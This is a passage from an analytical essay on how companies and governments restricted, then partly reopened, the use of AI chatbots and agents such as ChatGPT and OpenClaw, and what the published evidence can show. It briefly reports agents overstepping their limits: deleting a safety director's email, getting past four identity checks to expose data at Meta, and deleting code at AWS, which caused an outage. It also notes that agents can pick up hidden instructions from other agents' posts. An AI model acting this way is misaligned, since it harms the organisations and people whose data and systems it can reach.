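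The temporary restriction lasted three years. The phone and appliance division opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to its staff on 12 June 2026, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). Gauss stayed in use because it connects to the company's internal systems. Nam wrote on 11 June that the chip division had not yet set a date, but TechBriefly (2026) reports that it was already using Claude and added ChatGPT on 12 June. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding agent Codex for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, including those in the chip division, and for phone and appliance staff worldwide.

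This reversal doesn't prove that the ban failed, because Samsung could have been right both to ban the consumer product and to approve the business one. When Samsung imposed the ban, OpenAI could train its models on what ordinary users typed, and had only just promised to exclude business customers' conversations automatically. The version Samsung approved in 2026 lets the company manage users, access and security settings. Samsung's executives said they wanted faster "AI transformation" and a wider choice of tools. They didn't say that staff had been ignoring the ban.

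The ban also kept employees from saving time with ChatGPT, though. Danish chatbot users reported saving about 3 percent of their working hours. At that rate, a Samsung employee who would have used ChatGPT throughout the ban lost about four working weeks, minus whatever time Gauss saved. Samsung would have to weigh that loss against the leaks the ban prevented, which are hard to count. Even if no leak had followed, the ban might not be the reason, because companies tend to impose bans just after a cluster of incidents, when the number of incidents is likely to fall anyway.

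The new policy also covers more than chatbots. OpenAI suggests that employees, even those with no technical background, use Codex to create internal tools, websites and automated workflows. Canale and Soulis expect such scripts to accumulate, so Samsung now has to keep track of the ones its approved agent creates.

By May 2023, the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix and the steelmaker POSCO had banned chatbots at work, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup had banned or restricted them. Enterprise DNA's *Samsung, SK, and LG Put AI Agents on Every Desk*, citing The Korea Herald, reports that all three Korean groups have reversed AI bans and are deploying agents across their workforces. The companies compete with one another and buy from the same few suppliers, so one approval makes the next more likely whether or not the first went well, and the three decisions are not independent evidence.

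### Restrictions on OpenClaw

The best-known restrictions on OpenClaw date from the first weeks after it became popular.

| Who | When (2026) | What the restriction covered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive | 26 January | A warning to staff | Tests on isolated cloud machines, then a product for OpenClaw users |
| Kakao | Early February | The internal network and work devices | A public link between OpenClaw and Kakao's services |
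| Naver | Early February | Use inside the company | Claude Code for all its engineers by June |
| Danggeun | Early February | OpenClaw and Moltbook inside the company | Unclear |
| One executive at Meta | February | His team's regular work laptops | Personal agents spreading at Meta by March |
| Chinese state bodies and banks | March | Office devices and, for some staff, personal phones on the office network | Unclear |

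The Korean companies Naver (a search engine), Kakao (a messaging service) and Danggeun (a second-hand marketplace) all told employees, including developers, that they were restricting OpenClaw, according to *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026). Kakao confirmed its rule and said it wanted to protect company information. Naver and Danggeun were reportedly blocking the program as well as forbidding it. Seo mentions no exceptions or penalties at any of the companies.

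Danggeun also blocked Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, according to Bizhankook's *'AI-Focused' Naver and Kakao*. This is sensible because an agent that reads other agents' posts could pick up hidden instructions from them.

Kakao's rule covers only the internal network and work devices. Unless another Kakao rule forbids it, an employee could still run OpenClaw at home and connect it to a work account. People in Korea were buying suitable machines, though this doesn't show that anyone at Kakao did. Asiae's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reports that major online shops had sold out of the Mac mini and that Apple was quoting delivery times of over a month.

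Not everyone in the Korean industry agreed with the bans. Asiae quotes Kim Sunghoon, chief executive of the AI company Upstage, who felt "surprise, fear, and excitement" while using OpenClaw and related services. He urged people to be careful but to test and build as much as they could. A company could follow that advice by running a pilot on machines that hold no customer data.

Naver and Kakao both later became more open to agents, in different ways. Naver gave Claude Code to its entire engineering unit, which Shopifreaks' *Anthropic opens a Seoul office as Claude spreads through Korean giants* (2026) calls the largest enterprise deployment in Asia. Claude Code is a different agent from OpenClaw, so Naver could have approved it while still blocking OpenClaw.

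Kakao helped its customers use OpenClaw, which it had barred from its own offices. DigitalToday reports that OpenClaw now works with PlayMCP, Kakao's public platform for MCP servers. A user's agent can reach Kakao's calendar, maps and other services through the platform, as well as about 200 outside servers. The user connects the agent with a one-time token that expires after ten minutes, and can disconnect it from a settings menu. The two policies may be consistent, because customers who connect their own calendars put their own data at risk, while an employee's agent could expose everyone's.

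### How one manager's instruction became a ban by Meta

In *Meta and Other Tech Firms Restrict OpenClaw Use Amid Mounting Security Fears*, Hills relays a Wired interview with an unnamed Meta executive who feared a privacy breach. He had told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Several accounts, including the OECD database entry with AI-generated text, overstate this instruction as a ban by Meta.

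An instruction to one team about one kind of laptop would leave other teams free to use OpenClaw, and perhaps let that team try it on a separate machine. Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose email OpenClaw deleted, was running it the same month. Anyone counting bans from headlines would therefore include a company-wide ban that may never have existed.

Within weeks, Meta was encouraging employees to use agents it had chosen. Calcalist's *Zuckerberg turns to AI to run Meta more efficiently* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta wanted to give every employee an AI assistant. Personal agents such as "My Claw" were becoming popular among staff. They ran on employees' work computers and could open chats, email and work files, and contact colleagues or their agents. My Claw's name suggests a link to OpenClaw, but Calcalist doesn't confirm one.

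That is broad access for an agent on an ordinary computer. It may explain why employees liked these agents, but it also means Meta's approval did not include the narrow limits Singapore's regulator recommends.

Approved agents have caused accidents at large technology companies. Tech Brew reports that an agent at Meta got past four identity checks and exposed sensitive data, though this may be the same incident as the one with the forum answer. At Amazon Web Services, a misconfigured agent reportedly deleted a large piece of code and tried to recreate it, causing a 13-hour outage. Like the earlier cases, these failures don't show whether approved agents are safer than unapproved ones.

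Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse, the personal agent Meta now offers, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. This keeps the agent away from the files on its user's laptop. But an employee can use a cloud agent without installing anything, so a ban on installing OpenClaw wouldn't cover it and a scan of office laptops might not find it. An employer would instead have to control which outside services can connect to its accounts, as in the Vercel case.

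### Enterprise versions of OpenClaw

Some organizations that restricted OpenClaw may have been waiting for a version they could manage, which the project announced in September 2026. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) writes that few organizations had deployed persistent agents almost a year after OpenClaw's launch, and that IT departments in most organizations ban such programs by default. Many organizations had told the project that they first needed a stronger common standard for security and governance.

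Only 6 percent of Danish respondents said their employer banned chatbots, so if Lin is right, employers treat agents far more strictly. But Lin gives no count, and the organizations that contact the project may not be typical. The project also benefits from describing bans as a problem its new product solves. But its admission that few organizations use persistent agents is more credible because it is unflattering.

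OpenClaw Enterprise lets administrators manage many agents from one place. Several teams can share an installation, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. Administrators can set detailed permissions, keep records for audits, and replace the language model or the isolated environment an agent runs in. A language model also reviews some of the agents' actions. The software is free, and companies can run it on their own servers.

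The project's developers considered this version ready for internal pilots in September and planned a full release by the end of the year. It began at OpenAI, which donated it to the independent OpenClaw Foundation, and the software company Red Hat and the chipmaker Nvidia have helped develop it. All three companies can profit from the software without charging for it, because OpenAI sells access to models, Red Hat sells the systems on which companies run such programs, and Nvidia sells the chips.

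OpenAI and Red Hat are also the two pilot users Lin names. At OpenAI, OpenClaw agents have full access to codebases and plug-ins. An OpenAI engineer, RJ Marsan, describes an agent called Androidclaw that responds to complaints about the company's software. It can trace a fault, write a fix, publish the proposed change with a video as evidence, and merge it into the product's code. Lin doesn't say whether a person approves the change before the agent merges it.

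This pilot shows that an approved agent can be attractive if it has enough access. It is weak evidence for safety, since a colleague's praise doesn't include the bad fixes or the number of incidents. OpenAI's experience also may not carry over to a bank or a hospital, because a leaked medical record can't be undone the way a faulty change to an app often can.

Red Hat promotes a related policy that it calls "bring your own agent". When it announced that it was joining the OpenClaw Foundation, Red Hat said it wanted developers to run the agents they prefer on the infrastructure they choose. The employee chooses the software and the company supplies a machine it controls, which is roughly the reverse of an ordinary bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policy.

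This might win over holdouts who dislike the company's standard agent. According to a technical post by Red Hat, OpenClaw by default provides little isolation, doesn't restrict access by user role, doesn't record the tools an agent calls and doesn't control connections to outside services. Red Hat's platform adds these protections around the agent without changing its code, so the same approach could work for other agents. The protections limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they don't help its language model recognize malicious instructions. The offer is also aimed at developers, and an accountant with an agent on a home computer may not know how to move it to Red Hat's platform.

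Nvidia has its own enterprise product, NemoClaw. Chaudhary (2026) treats it as a turning point in *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era*, an opinion piece that does not test the product. A buyer would need to know how often NemoClaw stops harmful actions, how often it blocks harmless ones, and how many employees give up their own agents to use it.

Massive, which sells access to public web data and warned its staff about OpenClaw in January, has since built and begun selling ClawPod, a web-access service for OpenClaw agents. Its case shows that a company can learn enough from a contained test to find a use for an agent it would not let onto its ordinary machines. Like Kakao's public link, ClawPod doesn't show what the company's own employees may now do.

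### Government restrictions

Governments had imposed similar bans on a chatbot a year earlier. In February 2025, South Korea blocked the Chinese AI service DeepSeek on official devices, after Australia and Taiwan had done so (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). Officials probably had little reason to evade the ban because they could do much the same work with another chatbot, whereas an official who loses a personal agent may have no approved replacement.

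On 5 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that a badly configured installation of OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks. It advised organizations to check whether their installations were open to the public internet and to strengthen identity checks and access controls. Bizhankook reports that the ministry did not forbid the program.

In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the notices, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026).

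Notices from some bodies banned the software for certain employees, on office computers and on personal phones that used the employer's network. Notices from others only required approval before use. According to one person, the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

Critics of bans predict that people will move their use of agents elsewhere. The rule on phones addresses this only on the office network, so an employee could switch the phone to mobile data and keep using the agent. Extending a ban to soldiers' families goes further and covers the home, where an ordinary employer has no authority.

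Several bodies also had to report existing OpenClaw installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. This resembles an amnesty for declared use, but Bloomberg's account doesn't mention any protection from punishment. A count of these reports would give a minimum for how many people had installed the program before the notices. It would leave out anyone who deleted the program or kept it without reporting it.

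At the same time, local government agencies in Chinese cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered start-ups subsidies worth millions of yuan to build on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba and several AI start-ups released their own versions that users could adopt with one click. One of these, MaxClaw, came out in late February, shortly before the notices. Bank employees could therefore be forbidden to use an agent at work while the government promoted the same technology elsewhere.

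There is a reasonable case for this combination. A state bank's agent could expose millions of accounts, while a start-up's agent can usually reach much less. If the potential damage differs that much, a government can lower total harm by banning agents at state banks and allowing them at start-ups. The ban is harder to enforce, however, when easy-to-use agents are widely available and bank employees get used to them at home.

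China also published advice for those who could still use the program. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the ministry's National Vulnerability Database issued security guidelines and that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. The headline's "bans" again overstates some of the notices, which allowed use with prior approval.

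Official guidance elsewhere mostly covers the conditions under which employers can use agents. An employer can follow the advice of Singapore's regulator, the six cybersecurity agencies and Britain's NCSC by not punishing people who report their agents, moving low-risk tasks to a restricted service and not allowing agents to do the others.

### Published figures on use

Few of these announcements include numbers, and the available figures mostly measure growth in approved use. Red Hat's chief executive, Matt Hicks, said that an internal system of research agents grew from 10 to nearly 200 agents in production. Futurum Group's *Red Hat Brings Developers, Product, and Operations to the Center* reports that every part of the company had contributed code to the system, including legal and sales teams that had never written code for production.

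This is good evidence that an approved channel can attract people who would otherwise not have built agents. Many of the people it attracted are probably newcomers, as the earlier model defines them. But the twentyfold increase can't be used in the break-even rule, because Red Hat had approved the first ten agents too. The number of agents also doesn't show how many employees use them, and Hicks gave no matching figure for incidents or for agents outside the system.

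A company needs a comparison group to tell whether its policy increased agent use. OpenAI announced in June that weekly users of Codex in Korea had increased by nearly 800 percent since 1 February, or almost ninefold. This nationwide figure mostly reflects growth before the Samsung deployment. A Korean company that approved Codex in June might see use rise steeply and credit its new policy, even though many of its employees would have started using the agent anyway.

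For a before-and-after study of a policy change, a company could count connections to known agent services, survey staff anonymously about agents they run at home, and track incidents it would notice under either policy, such as customers' complaints about emails sent in error. It could then compare the survey with its own records to estimate how much agent use it can see.

### Why successful cases can mislead

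Even accurate accounts of individual companies can't show which policy works better, because companies choose the policy that suits them. In the earlier example, the firm that can enforce a ban has $20,000 of total harm under it. The other firm can't enforce one, so it opens an approved channel and has $60,000 of harm. A ban would have raised the second firm's harm to $100,000, yet someone comparing the two firms might conclude that bans reduce harm by two-thirds.

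A company's reasons for changing its policy also make the policy's effects hard to isolate. Samsung imposed its ban after leaks and reversed it after safer products became available. If an employer approves agents only once it has good access controls, its later record reflects those controls as well as the approval. Another employer that approved agents without the controls could get a much worse result.

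Companies also decide what to publish. Suppose 100 companies open approved channels, and total harm falls at 40 of them and rises at 60. If half of the 40 publish their results but only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see 20 successes and three failures. They would conclude that approved channels usually work, although harm rose at most of the companies.

Public evidence about bans has a similar bias. Companies have little to announce when employees obey a ban, and may not know when employees secretly break it. Failures become public only if someone discovers them, as with the texting at US financial firms. Suppliers of agents also have good reason to publicize customers that drop their bans, but not those that keep them and are happy with the result.
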